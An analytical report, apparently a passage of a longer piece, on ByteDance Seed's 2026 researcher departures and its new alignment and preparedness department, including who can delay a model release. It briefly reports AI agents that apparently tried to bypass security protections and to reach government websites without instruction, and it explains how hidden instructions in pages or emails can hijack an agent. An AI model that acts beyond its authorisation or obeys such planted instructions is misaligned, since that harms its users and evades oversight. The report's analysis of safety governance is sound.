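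Seven leading researchers left Seed in 2025, among them Jiang Lu and Qiao Siyuan, according to a DoNews headline that November. Several members of the group joined Meta or Apple, and Xiang and Zhou temporarily took on some of their work. About 70 technical employees left in the year to April 2026, and nearly 30 went to Tencent to work on AI infrastructure and data systems, according to KrASIA's *ByteDance's Seed team loses 70 staff*. The moves to Tencent are more worrying than the overall loss, because they gave one competitor so many people who knew how Seed trains its models. In a department of 1,000 people, the overall loss would be about 7 per cent, which is not alarming in itself.

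These departures all came before the August regrouping, so it cannot have caused them. They may have encouraged it, since scattered data teams are easier to run as one department when some of their experienced members have left.

Huang Wenhao's departure, which the press reported in October 2026, came after the regrouping. Huang had led the training of the Yi-34B model at 01.AI and worked on model evaluation during his last period at Seed. *字节Seed大重组* suggests that this job was too narrow for him and that he may start a company, but it does not quote him on his reasons. A narrow role may well have driven him out, but the new departments did not create it, since his work had begun to shift towards evaluation in early 2025, about a year and a half before the regrouping.

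Zhou's case fits the argument better, if he has left. On 26 October the news site The Paper relayed reports that he had handed in his resignation and would start a company, perhaps in robotics. A person close to ByteDance replied that Zhou had not left, according to 第一财经's *Seedance核心研发负责人周畅被曝离职？* (2026). Five days later Z Finance said that he had left to build AI for the physical world, with money from a leading dollar fund. 凤凰网科技's *字节跳动Seed核心负责人周畅离职创业，方向Physical AI，获头部美元基金支持* (2026) repeats this and adds that ByteDance had not responded again.

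The reports could both be true. Zhou may have resigned but still been working out his notice on 26 October, so the denial could have been correct that day and out of date by the 31st. He has probably left, but ByteDance has not confirmed it, and 雷峰网 still treated the matter as uncertain in December.

凤凰网科技 reports that Zhou's responsibilities had shrunk in the second half of the year and that Zeng had taken over more of the work. She was also hiring language-model researchers, outside her usual field. Z Finance suggested that someone from TikTok might take over Zhou's remaining duties. The order of events is consistent with either of two explanations. Zhou may have decided to leave because he had lost part of a large job, or he may have told Wu of his plans early, after which Wu began handing his work to Zeng.

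## The alignment and preparedness department of October 2026

Two months after the August regrouping, Wu Yonghui gained a fifth department. On 13 October 2026 the news site The Paper reported that an internal email had announced the department, Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness, with Yan Lin (严林) as its head. Yan reports to Wu, according to TechNode's *ByteDance’s Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026). Alignment means making a model's behaviour match human intentions and the limits set for it. Preparedness is work on severe risks that more capable models may bring, such as help with biological weapons.

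Seed confirmed that the department exists a day later, when it advertised jobs there on its own WeChat account. Yan's appointment and the staff transfers are known only from reports of the email. 第一财经 credits its version to one of its own reporters, but its wording nearly matches The Paper's. ByteDance probably gave both outlets the text, as it seems to have done when Wu arrived in 2025.

### Safety work before October

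ByteDance formed its Responsible AI team in 2021, when its business was still mainly recommending videos and news. Li listed the company's principles as openness, accountability, fairness, privacy and security in *Bytedance's Responsible AI*, an undated text from his time at the AI Lab. His examples included transparent recommendation algorithms and varied recommendations.

By 2023 the team was also working on language models. In *Large Language Model Unlearning*, Yuanshun Yao, Xiaojun Xu and Yang Liu tried to remove unwanted behaviour from trained models. They reversed the usual training process on harmful answers, making them less likely, and trained the model to give unrelated answers to the same prompts. They also kept its answers to ordinary questions close to those of the original model. The method needed only examples of bad answers, which are easier to collect than good ones, and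 took about 2 per cent of the computing time of reinforcement learning from human preferences. But it starts from known faults, and Yan's department also has to prepare for unidentified risks.

Not all of the team's work was about safety. The first project on ByteDance Seed's *Responsible AI* page is PaSa, an agent that searches for academic papers, reads them and decides which references to follow. This suggests that the team was a general research group that studied safety among other subjects, although people who have trained an agent should be better at finding its weaknesses.

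The team came to Seed with the rest of the AI Lab. In August 2026, Seed appointed an unnamed head of "AI security". That job may have been close to Yan's, because "security" in Webull's machine translation almost certainly stands for 安全 (anquan), which can mean safety or security. Yan may even have been the person appointed.

### Yan Lin and the transferred staff

The whole Responsible AI team and some of the Chat team moved to the new department. The Chat staff already know how to change the behaviour of a model that the public will use. Wallstreetcn's *字节Seed单设安全部门* (2026) suggests that ByteDance combined the two groups to turn test results into product corrections faster. That explanation is plausible, though the Chat department also had people to spare. ByteDance has not said how many people came from each group or how they divide the work.

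Little is public about Yan. *字节Seed大重组* is the only report that mentions Yan's earlier post, as head of 校准 for the Doubao models. 校准 literally means "calibration", but here it may be a loose translation of "alignment". If so, Seed promoted the person already doing alignment work for its main product.

IT Home, a Chinese technology site, reported the news alongside two disclosures from American companies. On 30 September OpenAI said that its agents might have tried to bypass security protections, and that it had notified more than 100 outside organisations. On 9 October Anthropic disclosed that its agents had tried to access American government websites without anyone telling them to. These incidents made October a good time to announce a safety department, but they are unlikely to be why Seed created one if it had already appointed a safety head in August.

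### What the department is meant to do

The email lists five kinds of work, and the recruitment notice, as reported in 凤凰网's *字节跳动Seed成立AGI安全新部门，全球招募10位研究员* (2026), adds some detail.

- Model specifications are written rules for how a model should behave, for instance which requests it should refuse. Trainers and testers need the same rules, or they will disagree about what counts as a fault.
- Safety evaluations test what harm a model could do and how easily someone could trick it into doing it.
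- Alignment training changes the model itself. Seed wants to find better methods for every stage, from pre-training through fine-tuning on example answers to reinforcement learning. It also plans to have models attack and defend against one another automatically, so that the defences improve with each round.
- Protective systems work around the model, for example by blocking a dangerous request or stopping an action. They can still help where training has failed.
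- Risk monitoring covers models in use. The notice asks for ways to detect an unfamiliar risk, block it and trace its cause.

The email emphasises two areas. One is the safety of agents, which should complete a task without going beyond what the user has authorised. In June 2026 Seed released Seed2.1, a model that can handle files, use software tools and write and run code over many steps. It is available in Doubao and the programming tool TRAE, and to outside developers through Volcano Ark. Doubao alone had 382 million active users that month, according to QuestMobile figures cited by Wallstreetcn, though not all of them use agents.

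An agent that misunderstands a request may delete a file, whereas a chatbot would just give a bad answer. Someone can also turn an agent against its own user by hiding instructions in a web page, document or email that it reads. The security organisation OWASP included this kind of hijacking in its late 2025 list of the ten main risks of agents, along with the misuse of tools and access rights. Training alone can't remove such risks, because even a well-behaved model may make a mistake, and the damage then depends on what the user's software lets it access. The department will therefore need help from the product teams in Flow and Volcano Engine, which Yan does not control.

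The other area is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk. The fear is that a model could give someone without expert training enough help to make a weapon. Testing for this requires specialists who can tell a useful answer from a plausible one. Seed's protein models raise different biological concerns from a chatbot. None of the reports say whether Yan's department will test those models, or whether it will cover Seedance, where the obvious danger is faked video of real people.

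### Ten researchers

Seed is looking for ten researchers worldwide, to work in Beijing, Shanghai or San Jose. They would equal about 1 per cent of Seed's staff and would join the people already transferred to the department. AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) reports that Seed has promised the department computing capacity and research resources comparable to those of its frontier-model teams. This matters because safety training for a large model needs many of the same chips as the model's other training. But Seed gave no amount, and "comparable" could refer to computing power per researcher or per department. If the department is small, the second would give it much more.

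According to the recruitment notice, safety is no longer only a defence against risk, because it determines whether a model can be used at scale. This reasoning is convincing for agents, since a company that lets a model into its internal systems will want clear permissions and a record of every action, and will pay for them. It is much weaker for weapons risks, since hardly any customer will choose Doubao because it is less able to explain how to grow a pathogen. If ByteDance funds safety work according to its commercial value, work on agents will probably get most of the money.

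### Whether it is the first in China

The Paper called Seed the first frontier AI laboratory in China to set up a separate safety and alignment department. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* and AsiaOne attribute the claim to The Paper, while *字节Seed大重组* repeats it as fact. DoNews's reasoning is that other Chinese model developers have mostly left safety and alignment to company-wide compliance systems.

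The claim is too broad. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that trains the Intern family of models, already had a Center for Safe and Trustworthy AI in 2025. That July, it and the Beijing organisation Concordia AI published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models. Seed can be first only if "frontier AI laboratory" excludes such institutes.

The claim is plausible for commercial developers but hard to check, because Chinese companies seldom publish their internal structure. A company without such a department may still do safety research. In September 2025, for example, Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3Guard, a set of models that screen prompts and answers for harmful content. AsiaOne itself says only that major Chinese developers rarely announce a dedicated effort of this kind.

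### Who can delay a release

The new structure gives safety work a named head, Yan, with direct access to Wu. Yan has the same rank as the heads of the four departments created in August and can ask Wu for chips or staff without first persuading one of them. Anyone at Seed who finds a serious fault in a model also knows to report it to Yan.

Wallstreetcn objects that none of this shows what the department is allowed to do. ByteDance has not disclosed whether Yan's staff take part in model release decisions, or can demand further tests or suspend a feature. It has also not said which models they will evaluate or when outside testers will see them. For comparison, Wallstreetcn cites Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets capability levels in advance and requires stronger protections when a model reaches them.

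The objection is a good one, because a department that can only write a report before a release will have little influence if a product team has already announced the date. ByteDance's internal rules may give Yan more power than that, but the company could easily say so, and publishing the rules would make them harder to ignore.

Yan reports to Wu, who is also responsible for making Seed's models more capable. This arrangement makes sense because Seed wants to apply safety training at every stage, and only Wu has authority over everyone who runs those stages. If Yan needs different pre-training data, Wu can tell Li Chenggang to supply it. A safety office elsewhere in ByteDance would have to negotiate for such changes, and might see a model only when it was nearly finished.

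The arrangement is much worse when a test result threatens a release. Wu has to close the gap with the leading foreign laboratories, and would be judging a warning that could widen it. Yan depends on Wu for resources and probably for promotion. An honest manager in Wu's position could still delay a model, and ByteDance's leaders have said that they accept being behind for a while. But they said it about distillation, where the delay is supposed to produce better models later, and a delay for safety may not do that.

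On balance, Wu is the right person to oversee the training work but should not make the final decisions on dangerous capabilities. ByteDance could separate the two with a secondary reporting line, like the one Wu Di's model-serving platform has to Volcano Engine. No report mentions such a line from Yan to Liang Rubo, but it would at least ensure that the chief executive heard of a serious warning.

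Outside testing could also help, and Seed has said it wants independent evaluators and university partners. Such testing would be a real check if the evaluators could publish their findings before a release. ByteDance also has a legal reason to allow some outside testing. In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China and other agencies issued guidelines on agents that call for third-party evaluation, attack detection and control of permissions. Under the guidelines, users must have the final say over an agent's decisions, and an agent must not exceed what they have authorised. Much of the department's work on agents will therefore help ByteDance meet the regulators' demands.

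As of early December, the only public text clearly from the department is its recruitment notice, which is also on ByteDance Seed's website. A published model specification, or a safety report released with the next large model, would be better evidence of the department's influence than its place in the hierarchy.

### The other "safety" department

Yan's unit is easily confused with another new ByteDance unit that has 安全 in its name, the company-wide AI data unit (AI数据与安全部门). Cheng translates the name as "AI data and security", while TechNode calls it a department for AI data and safety. The unit is at the same level as Seed, so its head, Wang Yinglei (also known as Adam Wang), does not work for Wu.

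| | Alignment & Preparedness | AI data unit |
|---|---|---|
| Head | Yan Lin | Wang Yinglei |
| Position | Inside Seed | Beside Seed |
| Reported | October 2026 | August 2026 |
| Main work | Behaviour and risks of models | Training data for models |
| Staff | Not disclosed | About 1,000 |

*The two ByteDance units that press reports describe as working on AI safety.*

Wang's unit mainly supplies data. It also works out what data a model lacks and tests whether the new data has improved it. According to 字母榜, the unit must also deal with copyright, privacy and security, which probably explains its name. Cheng reports that at the start of 2026 ByteDance's data budget for world models and coding models alone was at least 10 million US dollars. Tencent has offered some of ByteDance's data staff up to three times their pay.

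字母榜 asks why ByteDance did not put a model researcher in charge. Wang came from TikTok, where he ran livestreaming and, before that, platform responsibility. That background suits a job that consists largely of managing suppliers and a big workforce. It should also help with the legal side of data, but it is less useful for judging whether a model could help make a weapon.

The two units may still overlap. In an undated job advertisement, ByteDance sought someone for its "Seed Global Data Team" to design safety evaluations and analyse the faults they revealed. Fu Yue's team, which ByteDance later merged into Wang's unit, was also called Global Data. If this is the same team, some of the people who test Seed's models for safety may now work outside Wu's department. They could then give Liang a second opinion on a model that Wu wanted to release, though nobody has reported that they have this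 role.
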